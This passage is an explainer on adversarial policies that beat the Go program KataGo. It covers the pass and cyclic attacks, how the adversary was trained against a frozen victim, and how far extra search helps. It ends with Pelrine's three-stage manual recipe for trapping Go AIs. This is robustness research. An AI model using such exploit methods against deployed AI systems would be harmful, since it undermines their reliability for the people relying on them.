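# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs and what they show about the programs' concepts

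## Go and how a program judges a position

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that wins by making one particular opponent blunder, using only legal moves. The best-known cases come from Go, a board game for two players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. It wins mainly with the cyclic attack, in which it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captures the ring before KataGo defends it. Human amateurs can easily see the danger. KataGo is far stronger than any person, and why it falls for the attack is partly a question about what it has learned to distinguish on a Go board. Answering that question requires some knowledge of the rules and of how such a program judges a position.

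### The rules

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points where the lines cross. Stones never move, but the opponent can capture and remove them. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent by the end.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group; diagonal contact does not count. An empty point next to a group along a line is one of its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. All the stones in a group share its liberties, so a liberty at one end also protects the stones at the other end from capture. A point that touches several stones of the same group counts only once. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent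 threatens to capture it on the next move.

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, which players call eyes. Suppose White surrounds a black group that has only one eye, a single empty point. White can fill the group's outside liberties and then play in the eye. That last stone has no liberties, but it also fills Black's last one, and the rules remove the opponent's stones first, so White captures the group and the white stone stays. This fails against two eyes because a white stone in either eye leaves Black a liberty in the other, and White would have to fill both in one turn. KataGo's rules document defines a strict formal version of this idea, the "pass-alive" group, which the opponent cannot capture even if the group's owner always passes.

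When a black group and a white group surround each other and neither has room for two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties. In the simplest races, whoever moves first wins if both groups have four liberties, but a group with five liberties beats a group with four no matter who moves first. Eyes and shared liberties complicate the count, and some races end in a standoff called seki, where whichever player moves first in the contested area loses stones.

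A ko is a pattern in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever. Black captures a stone, and White could restore the previous position by capturing the stone Black just played. The ko rule bars this immediate recapture. White has to play somewhere else first, preferably with a threat that Black must answer, and may then retake.

Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, reduced the game to ten short rules, and KataGo's developers and attackers both use a version of them. Their ko rule, called superko, forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules' area scoring, each player then gets one point for every stone of her colour on the board and one for every empty intersection that connects, through other empty intersections, only to her colour.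 White usually receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second, and the half-point in a komi such as 6.5 rules out ties.

People normally stop earlier than these rules suggest. They agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove those before counting. The unmodified Tromp-Taylor rules do not include this step. A hopeless stone still on the board when both players pass counts for its owner and prevents the other side from scoring the empty points around it. The version used in KataGo's training removes enemy stones inside provably safe areas, but otherwise a player must actually capture stones to get credit for them.

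Players of different strengths can even out a game with handicap stones, which the weaker player, as Black, places before White's first move. Amateur ranks rise from around 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then continue upwards from 1 dan, and a difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller gaps between ranks. The customary maximum handicap is nine stones, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional who received nine would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

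### Cyclic groups

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the work of Wang and colleagues, describes a cyclic group as an isolated group that loops around and connects to itself. Large groups in ordinary games tend to branch instead, with arms that end without rejoining.

Small loops are common in Go. Eight stones around one empty point make a loop, which any player recognises as an eye. Large loops that contain an enemy group and whose own survival is still in doubt are unusual. A group forms a loop only if it connects back to itself, so an enemy surrounded by two separate groups, or by one group and the edge of the board, is not necessarily inside a loop. Cyclic groups are "normally very rare", according to the website. KataGo's developer has guessed that large ones whose safety is not already settled appear in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, and in top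 professional play a notable case appears only every few years.

### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

KataGo's design follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. *AlphaZero* started from random play with no knowledge except the rules, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. Its core is a neural network, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) writes in one line:

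$$\mathbf{p}, v = f_\theta(\mathbf{z}^0)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^0$ is the position in numerical form and $\theta$ is the millions of numbers adjusted during training. The network's policy head gives $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each possible next move. Its value head, which is the program's learned value function, gives $v$, an estimate of the probability that the player to move will win. Both heads use the same internal processing of the board.

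A program can play without search by choosing the move that its policy head rates highest. It plays better with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet. The search adds that position, runs the network on it, and averages the new estimate into the scores of all the positions it passed on the way. The number of positions that the program examines in this way before a move is its number of visits. Playing without search is also called playing with one visit.

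The choice at each fork follows a formula. In KataGo's version, which Wu (2019) sets out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the walk takes the move $c$ with the highest

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(c)}$$

where $V(c)$ is the average estimate among the positions already examined after that move, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for it, $n(c)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries at that fork. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising and have had little attention. Take a fork with 100 tries so far. An untried move with a policy probability of 1% gets a bonus of 0.11. A move at 50% gets the same bonus after the search has already tried it 49 times. So a move that the policy head thinks unlikely can wait a long time for its first look. At the end the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

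Search therefore relies on the network's policy head to guide which moves it explores and on the value head to score the positions it reaches. A real result replaces the value head's estimate only when a line of play reaches the end of the game. If the value head misjudges a whole family of positions, averaging over more of them won't help much until the search is deep enough to reach positions the value head judges correctly.

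The program trains by playing games against itself with search switched on. Training adjusts the policy head to match how the search distributed its visits, and the value head to predict who won. Search picks slightly better moves than the network does alone, so the targets stay slightly better than the network's own output, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. Nobody labels groups as living or races as lost. Each game gives the value head only what Wu calls "one noisy binary result", and the value head isn't trained on positions that self-play never reaches.

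### What KataGo adds

KataGo also begins from random play and learns from no human games. Wu aimed to reduce the computation needed for training. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, his program overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo had used. Volunteers have since continued the training on their own machines.

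One of KataGo's main additions is a prediction of ownership. For every point on the board, its network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for which player will own that point at the end of the game. Wu reasons that if a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, whereas a map of final ownership does. When he removed the ownership and score predictions from a shorter training run, reaching the same strength took about 1.65 times as long. According to Wang and colleagues, the ownership output plays no part in choosing moves. It still shows observers which groups the network predicts will survive.

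KataGo is also given some hand-coded Go knowledge. AlphaZero's input was essentially the stones, the recent moves and the rules. Wu added markers for stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, for pass-alive areas, and for ladders. In a ladder, one player repeatedly puts a group in atari until it can no longer escape, a tactic that had troubled earlier self-play programs. Training took about 1.55 times as long without these inputs and two small endgame shortcuts, so they speed up learning but aren't essential to it. All three liberty markers are off for a group with four or more liberties, so if the network counts those liberties, it has to do so from the stones.

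How it could do so depends on the architecture. Wu's network is convolutional. After the first layer, each layer combines the information at a point with that of its immediate neighbours, so information about one side of the board must pass through many layers to reach the other. A few layers also mix in averages and maximums taken over the entire board, which Wu calls global pooling. On July 29, KataGo (2026) announced its first official release to support transformers, an architecture in which any part of the board can exchange information directly with any other. The announcement described these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The KataGo networks that researchers attacked between 2022 and 2024 were convolutional.

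### What "superhuman" rests on

Go players' strength is commonly given as an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 76% of games, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%. Estimates of KataGo's rating on the human scale are indirect. Wang and colleagues start from ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. They assume that it would beat the best living player, rated 3,845, at least 90% of the time, which puts it some 400 points higher. They estimate that ELF's final version was about 150 points stronger still, that the best KataGo network of 2019 was about equal to that, and that KataGo's 2022 network without search was 1,657 points weaker, at roughly 2,738, the level of a weak professional. This roughly agrees with rankings on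 the KGS Go server, where a slightly earlier network, also without search, was about level with a top-100 European player.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) extended the scale to later networks and compared their ratings with 3,877, the highest any human had reached by May 2024.

| Visits per move | KataGo network | Estimated Elo | Compared with people | Source |
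|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2022 | 2,738 | Weak professional | Wang and colleagues |
| 8 | 2022 | 3,063 | Within the world's top 500 | Wang and colleagues |
| 64 | December 2023 | 3,951 | Above the human record | Tseng and colleagues |
| 64 | May 2024 | 3,967 | Above the human record | Tseng and colleagues |
| 128 | 2022 | no figure | Superhuman beyond about this point | Wang and colleagues |
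| 512 | 2022 | 4,500 | Over 600 points above the top player | Wang and colleagues |
| 4,096 | 2022 | about 5,124 | About 1,250 points above the record | Tseng and colleagues |

The last figure follows from Tseng and colleagues' rating of a specially hardened variant at 5,017 with 4,096 visits, 107 points below the 2022 network. By the Elo formula, the strongest human on record would win about one game in 1,300 against such an opponent.

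The exact numbers are uncertain. Wang and colleagues point out that twenty wins out of twenty are statistically compatible with a true win rate of 83%. The chain of comparisons also assumes that strength is transitive, so that A's margin over C can be calculated from A's margin over B and B's margin over C. An adversarial policy that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs violates that assumption. Still, the gap at high visits is so wide that KataGo would count as superhuman in the ordinary sense even if the estimates were off by a good deal. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best professionals, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with two handicap stones. "Superhuman" in this sense describes results against opponents who are trying to play good Go, and those results don't guarantee that the program judges every position soundly.

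### One number and many distinctions

Suppose the value head gives White a 99% chance of winning. A strong player might agree, and explain that Black's large group on the left has one eye and too few liberties to win the capturing race. The value head gives only the number. Its 99% could come from the same distinction between living and dead groups, or from a cruder pattern that matches it in nearly all the games the network was trained on. The ownership map narrows the possibilities by showing which stones the network predicts will be captured, but it doesn't show why, so neither output is enough to tell whether the network divides up positions the way people do.

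The word "concept" can mean almost anything when applied to a network. Here it means a distinction that a player or network registers, uses in choosing moves, and applies correctly to unfamiliar cases. For example, a beginner has the concept of atari if she notices that a group has only one liberty left, acts on it, and does so in shapes she has never seen before. KataGo's input marks groups with one liberty, but that alone doesn't give the network the concept, because it might ignore the marker or respond to it sensibly only in familiar positions.

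Ordinary games are a poor test of the last condition, because a crude regularity and the real distinction nearly always give the same answer in them. Positions where the two give different answers are more informative. An experimenter can take a position that the network misjudges, change a stone or two, and see whether its estimate changes when a person's would. She can also compare the network's internal activity on the two boards, which may show that it registers a difference even when it chooses the wrong move.

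## How a trained opponent found the attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. They were looking for positions where a crude regularity doesn't match the real distinction, which are slow to find by watching a strong program's ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), the first version of the work, described an attack that many Go players dismissed as a trick of the scoring rules. The researchers blocked that trick, ran the training again, and got the cyclic attack.

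### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary makes only legal moves. The attackers can feed any position to the victim's network and read the output, but they cannot see the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. The victim is frozen, so it does not learn from its losses. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program can attack it under these conditions, and KataGo is free to download.

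A high win rate alone would not show that the adversary had found a weakness, because with enough computing power the researchers could have trained a stronger KataGo that would also win. They therefore tracked how much computing power the training used. They also looked for a player that beat the adversary but lost to the victim, since an adversary that was simply stronger at Go than the victim would not lose to such a player.

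Wang and colleagues trained the adversary using AlphaZero's method, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. They call this victim-play. In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides, but the adversary learned only from its own turns, because training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

The researchers started the adversary's network from random weights. Under their own rules, they could not copy the victim's weights. They also expected a fresh start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy of KataGo might just have become a slightly stronger KataGo. The adversary's network is also small, and by their measurements, one evaluation takes about 1/48 of the computation that the largest victim network needs.

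A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, and a long run of losses carries little information about what to do differently. The adversary kept KataGo's extra predictions, such as who will own each point at the end, so it could learn about the board even from games it lost. It also trained against a curriculum of gradually stronger victims. KataGo's developers have published checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved at successive stages of its training. The adversary started against an early checkpoint and moved to the next when it was winning more than half its games. After the last checkpoint, the researchers could strengthen the victim further by giving it more visits.

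As Wang and colleagues write, their approach was not a large conceptual advance. Timbers and colleagues had already published a method in 2020 that combined AlphaZero-style training with a model of a fixed opponent. However, the strength of the program that Timbers and colleagues attacked is hard to establish, while KataGo was known to be superhuman.

### Searching with a model of the opponent

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will find good replies. That is sensible in self-play, but it makes the search undervalue traps. Suppose a move loses if the victim answers at one particular point and wins otherwise, and the victim's policy head gives that answer a probability of only 2%. An ordinary search tries the answer, finds that it refutes the move, and gives that answer more and more visits. The move ends up with a poor score, even though it would succeed against this victim 98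 times in 100.

The adversary's search corrects for this by using the victim's own network to choose the victim's moves in the tree. On the adversary's turns, the search picks moves by KataGo's usual formula. On the victim's turns, the sampling form of the search draws a move at random according to the probabilities from the victim's policy head. In the example above, about 98% of the walks through the tree would run into the trap, which would raise the move's average score.

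The averaging changes as well. The score of a move $c$ becomes

$$V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\,\hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the positions that the search has examined after $c$ and $\hat V(x)$ is the estimate for each one. The weight $w(x)$ is 1 if the adversary is to move or the game is over, and 0 if the victim is to move. This fits the way the adversary trains, since its network has learned only from positions where it was to move.

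Sampling from the policy head exactly models a victim that plays without search, except that KataGo by default averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board. A refined version of the sampling search does the same averaging. Against a victim that does search, this model underestimates how often the victim will find the saving move.

The recursive form removes this error. Each time the adversary's search reaches a position where it is the victim's turn, the adversary runs a complete new search for the victim and uses the result. With the right settings, this exactly models a victim that uses search, apart from the randomness of the search, but the added computation grows in proportion to the victim's visits. An adversary with 600 visits that simulates 100 for the victim needs about 60,000 extra evaluations per move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with sampling and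 used recursion only for selected tests.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search, facing six successive checkpoints that ended with the 2022 network. Training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 GPU. KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used about 0.13% as much compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 test games against the 2022 network without search.

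It did so while playing terrible Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, has two games in which Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat this adversary by more than 250 points each.

The adversary takes one corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board, and places some weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) goes through the scoring of one such game, in which the adversary plays Black. White could easily capture the three black stones in its area, but the automatic count removes only stones that are provably dead. These stay on the board because they could still live if White never defended. All the empty space around them therefore touches both colours and counts for neither player, while Black gets every point in the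 corner and wins.

Wang and colleagues checked 250 of these games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. In every game, after KataGo placed its last stone, its value head put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted that KataGo would win by 134.5 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86.3.

Just before the end of the same games, the adversary's own network had a root mean squared error of about 1.8 points, compared with about 223 for KataGo's network. A neural network can evidently learn to evaluate these endings. The researchers conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned to because these endings look so different from its self-play games.

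Wang and colleagues compared the adversary with several hand-written strategies to test whether it was doing more than scattering stones across the board. The most successful of these strategies, which plays random legal moves around the edge, won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. The hand-written strategies won mostly because of komi and almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. It also became specialised as it adapted to the 2022 network, and its win rate against the checkpoint it had started on fell to about 22%.

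A little search was enough to stop the attack. With sampling, the adversary's win rate dropped from 100% against KataGo without search to 15.3% against KataGo with 8 visits. The recursive form won 87.8% of games against 8 visits but only 8% against 16, and by 32 visits the attack had stopped working. *Pass attack*, the website's account of these games, puts the practical limit at about 8 visits. The first version of the paper had reported a 54% win rate against 64 visits, which would have meant beating an opponent near the level of the best human players. The later, much lower figures come from repeating the tests with settings closer to normal match play.

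### The scoring objection and the patch

Go players on the Online Go Server's forum were unimpressed. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, one user wrote that the researchers hadn't beaten KataGo: "they just beat the server, or the ruleset". Two people scoring the same game would have removed the stray stones as dead, and KataGo would have won overwhelmingly.

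One version of the charge, which doesn't hold up, was that KataGo had trained under more favorable rules and was now losing under rules it had never learned. In a LessWrong discussion named after the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, two commenters made this argument and then withdrew it. KataGo's training rules remove dead stones only inside provably safe areas, and KataGo's area was not provably safe. One of the researchers replied that KataGo would not have won under any area-scoring rules it has ever supported. The network also receives the current rules as part of its input. David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimated that the exact rule variant made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting variants whose differences, such as in the ko rule, shouldn't matter here.

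KataGo has an option to pass more readily once a game is practically over, which spares human opponents a tedious clean-up. Wang and colleagues had switched it off, so it doesn't explain the early passes. Gleave and colleagues say KataGo has no built-in notion of how people play Go, so they regard its safety from this attack under human rules as largely luck.

A better objection in the LessWrong thread is that the losing pass matters little even if all of this is true, because the policy head only suggests moves for the search to check. According to the thread, Wu could reproduce the pass with the policy head alone, but not once KataGo had even a tiny search. When the search tries a pass and then a pass in reply, it reaches a finished game with a definite result, so it no longer needs the value head's estimate. One commenter also doubted that training had taught KataGo to avoid such passes,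 since the positions where they lose may hardly occur in self-play.

It is fair to conclude that the pass attack exposed a real error in KataGo's network, under rules the network had trained on, and that the error had almost no effect on KataGo as people use it. The attack also reveals little about how KataGo judges groups of stones, because KataGo correctly judged that it could capture the intruding stones but was wrong about whether it still had to.

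The researchers then wrote a patch by hand that prevents KataGo from passing while it still has a legal move outside its own provably safe territory, and from filling in that territory. The pass adversary lost all 1,600 of its test games against the patched KataGo, which confirms that passing early had caused KataGo's defeats.

The patch introduced a small new weakness. In a seki the right move is often to pass, which the patched program isn't allowed to do. Wang and colleagues describe a position in which ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. An adversary from another of their training runs consistently exploited this weakness, but it lost to KataGo without the patch. Any new attack therefore had to be tested on the unpatched program as well.

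### The cyclic attack

A user on the Online Go Server's forum had written that they would love to see a "true" adversarial attack on KataGo but weren't sure it was possible. By 30 November 2022, the thread linked to a new version of the paper that contained such an attack.

The researchers repeated their training against patched victims, with a much longer curriculum. The adversary first played eleven checkpoints without search, from a very early, weak network up to the 2022 one. It then played the 2022 network with more and more visits, up to 131,072, and had to win 75% of its games before each increase. Training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a V100, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and most of that went to the victim's search towards the end. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total.

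One game illustrates the attack, with this kind of adversary playing White against a patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opens so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. These stones are dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounds them. From move 74 the adversary slowly builds a wall around the surrounding stones. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's group closes into a loop with the "dead" stones inside it and White's wall outside. KataGo can still rescue the group with a simple move until White's move 189, but it plays elsewhere. After that the loop cannot escape, and the game continues for another 109 moves with KataGo hopelessly behind.

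This is how the adversary did against KataGo networks that had not yet trained on cyclic positions:

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 2022, with the patch | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Larger network, December 2022 | 200 | 50 of 50 |

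The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. It did slightly better against the unpatched program than against the patched one, so the attack does not depend on the patch. The attack does not depend on the scoring rules either, because the adversary actually captures the stones. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half the compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program when that program used 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to the program's training in December 2022, but Tseng and colleagues found that newly tuned adversaries could still beat the resulting networks.

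The adversary wins by large margins. In the sample games on *Cyclic attack*, another page of the project's website, it beats KataGo without search by between 106.5 and 137.5 points. When the attack fails, the adversary loses just as heavily, including one loss by 231.5 points against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It gives away most of the board to set up the capture and has no other way to win if the capture fails.

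Like the pass adversary, this one is weak at ordinary Go. The researchers put it on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, the rank of a novice. KataGo with 4,096 visits would beat a human of that rank every time, so the results form the circle the researchers were looking for: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

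### How the strategy changed during training

The adversary used other methods before it arrived at loops. To trace the change, the team's Go expert reviewed randomly chosen games taken at intervals of about a tenth of the training, with five games against each of four patched victims. Whenever the adversary won, it did so by capturing something important that KataGo had misjudged, but what it captured and how it did so changed a good deal over the training.

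Early in training, the adversary regularly beat only the weakest checkpoint, and the expert could find no consistent plan in its games. The victim could often have saved its stones until just before they were captured. Wang and colleagues take these games as a sign that KataGo's early networks have trouble judging liberties in many kinds of positions when they play without search.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a recognisable plan and reliably beat even the 2022 network when it played without search. It got KataGo to build one very large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo's last mistake was often to fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, which lost the whole group. The group was sometimes a loop but more often had another shape, so an explanation that concerns only loops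 can't account for all of the network's misjudgments at this stage. The plan still won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

Meanwhile, the weakest checkpoint started to lose less often. According to the expert, it made many defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group even though it understood the trap no better than before. KataGo's stronger networks had presumably learned not to waste moves like that.

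From about 270 million training steps onwards, the adversary mostly tried to set up loops, but it had little success against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps. The expert measured how many moves lay between the victim's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture. Against a victim searching with 4,096 visits, attacks succeeded only when this gap was at least three moves, and many of the adversary's traps still had a shorter gap. Near the end of training, the adversary learned to set up loops whose fate was decided further in advance, and then it began to beat strong victims consistently.

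In most of the games KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for almost the whole game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Occasionally the estimate swung up and down first. In one game, it changed sharply several times between moves 196 and 204, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates for the same games changed more slowly and were less extreme.

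The adversary also misjudges some of these positions. In each of ten losses that the expert examined, it had formed a loop or come within one stone of forming one. In four of them it could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn, but didn't. One reason is that its sampling search models a victim that doesn't search, so the adversary may conclude that KataGo won't defend and that the capture can wait. KataGo does search, and it then defends. Wang and colleagues tried the recursive search on five positions of this kind, taken from games against a victim with a million visits. The adversary found the right move in two of the five with 10 simulated visits for the victim, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. Its win rates are therefore a lower limit on how often KataGo can be beaten in this way.

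### What more search does

With unlimited search, a program would play out every continuation to the end and could not be wrong about any group. The adversary's win rate does fall as KataGo searches more, from 100% without search to 72% at 10 million visits. But this could happen even if KataGo doesn't judge loops any better. The adversary's model of KataGo becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. Search could also change KataGo's style so that it forms fewer loops. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not she can recognise it.

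The researchers also tested an older version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. With the recursive search, which gave it an accurate model of the victim, it won all 90 games at every setting they tried, up to 128 visits for the victim. It did worse with sampling, so at least part of the decline comes from the first of these effects, the adversary's mistaken expectations.

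To deal with the other complications, the researchers examined single positions instead of counting wins. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to the older adversary with 1,600 visits and found the last point in each where KataGo could still have won. He chose positions where good and bad moves were clearly different. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and noted which move it ranked first. Some moves were inconclusive, usually because they were threats that the opponent had to answer and only delayed the decision.

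They did the same with six more positions in which the capture was only three moves away. The table gives the results for both sets:

| Visits | Ten positions: correct | Inconclusive | Wrong | Six short traps: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

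More search helps even when the loop is already on the board, so its benefit doesn't come only from changing how the adversary behaves or which shapes KataGo plays. But it takes a lot of computation. KataGo needed roughly 30 times its original visits to solve half of the ten positions, and more than 300 times to solve eight. In one case it found the right move at 50,000 visits but went back to an inconclusive one at 100,000. Only one short trap was still unsolved at 500,000 visits, and KataGo failed to solve it at a million but succeeded at 2.5 million. These are small samples of hand-picked positions, so the exact counts shouldn't carry much weight.

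The fully trained adversary overcomes the extra search by setting deeper traps, in which more moves separate the victim's last chance to prevent the capture from the capture itself. The expert measured this gap in 25 of the older adversary's wins against a victim using 1,600 visits, and in 25 of the final adversary's wins against one using 10 million. The average rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Six of the games against 1,600 visits had a gap of three moves, while none of those against 10 million had a gap below five.

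Two extra moves make this kind of search much harder. The number of possible continuations multiplies with each move, and KataGo's value head keeps scoring a line of play as a win until it gets close to the capture. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, again at its last chance to win. Given a billion visits for a single move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

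Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many when it beat four top professionals. A billion visits is around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes KataGo more robust but will not remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware.

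### Other programs

An adversary that trains against one network might learn only that network's quirks. Even different checkpoints of KataGo seem to have partly different weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues trained separate adversaries against the 2022 network and an earlier, weaker checkpoint, each did better against the victim it had trained on, at every level of search they tested.

The researchers then tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 visits per move, and Leela Zero, an open-source program that also follows AlphaZero's design, with up to 40,000. At these settings, both programs win most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, a level the researchers consider superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

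Those rates are low compared with the ones against KataGo, but still far higher than a player of about 17 kyu should manage, since the best professionals almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. Thirteen wins are too few for a good estimate of how badly the two programs misjudge loops. The low rates are probably due more to the adversary's fixed habits than to any resistance in its opponents, since the team's Go expert, who could adapt during play, later beat Leela Zero with the same strategy and no computer assistance.

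## What people see in these positions and how they play the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who beat Leela Zero, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's game records. The team's notes on one of these, the 1,600-visit game outlined earlier, show when a person's judgment of the board starts to differ from KataGo's.

### One game, stage by stage

KataGo plays Black and the adversary plays White. KataGo's early confidence is justified, since Black would also have a large advantage after such an opening in a high-level human match. No group is in danger yet, and a beginner might not be able to tell who is ahead.

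A beginner who has learned about eyes would also agree with KataGo that the square of four white stones, begun at move 20, is dead. Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the trap work. KataGo is already strong in the area where the trap will close, so it seems able to ignore several of White's moves there safely.

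The two judgments begin to differ after move 74, when White starts to surround the ring of black stones around the square in the top left. A beginner can see the danger knowing little more than the rules. The ring must connect to other black stones, make two eyes, or capture enough white stones to escape. Each of these gets harder as White's wall closes, so at some point Black has to play a move to make the ring safe. KataGo has more than fifty turns between moves 74 and 189 but never plays such a move, apparently because it still rates a win as nearly certain.

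Black's last chance to save the ring comes just before White's move 189. According to the notes, one marked point would save it, and there are other straightforward moves. Any person who normally played at KataGo's level would find them trivially, and even someone who had played for a few months or less might find one. After that, a person could count the liberties and see that the ring was lost, well before KataGo's estimate collapsed.

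KataGo's mistake therefore concerns its own surrounding group, not the stones inside it. The claim about what a beginner would notice is an expert's judgment, not a test result, but games between people and the adversary provide some evidence.

### Novices against the adversary

Tony Wang, the novice who easily beat the pass adversary, also played two games against the strongest cyclic adversary. According to *Human games*, he won comfortably, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. His margins against the pass adversary were much larger, so the cyclic adversary evidently plays somewhat better Go. It is still weak, with a rank of about 17 kyu on KGS.

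Against human opponents, the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, as it did against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling the humans better would have helped much, since the adversary also does poorly against KataGo checkpoints it hasn't trained on.

These results don't show whether novices see the trap. Wang knew about the attack before he played. A rank of 17 kyu means that the adversary won roughly half its games against players of that rank, and some of those wins may have come from capturing rings. A novice can also escape without noticing any danger, by making the same kind of needless defensive move that sometimes saved KataGo's weakest checkpoint.

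The same doubt applies when KataGo survives. In six of the ten games the team's expert examined in which the adversary lost, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. KataGo had broken through the wall, either by capturing some of the wall's stones or by connecting the ring to another group. That could mean KataGo had recognised the threat, but most of these moves would also have been sensible ways to finish a game it was winning easily.

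### How Pelrine plays the attack

Seeing the danger takes much less skill than carrying out the attack. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), an explainer on LessWrong, says its readers probably couldn't beat KataGo. It estimates from Pelrine's tournament record that he is a 6-dan amateur and compares this to an international master in chess, which is well above an ordinary club player but below a professional.

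Pelrine's method has three stages:

1. He places a small group in an area where the program is strong and lets the program surround it, or lures it into doing so. The surrounding stones become the ring.
2. He surrounds the ring. His outer stones don't need to be safe themselves as long as the ring can't break out to the rest of the board.
3. He makes the capture certain before the program defends, filling the ring's liberties while the program plays elsewhere.

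Throughout, he also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The LessWrong explainer gives much the same recipe and adds that the inner group should have barely enough room to live, although a player can also start from dead stones. It advises the attacker to start filling liberties even though a normal count of the capturing race may suggest that the attacker can't win it. The program will often answer with the small, slack moves that such programs play when far ahead. Some of its moves do require an answer, and a strong player's skill presumably matters in recognising which ones.

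Wang and colleagues annotated four of Pelrine's games, and the stages appear in the same order in each:

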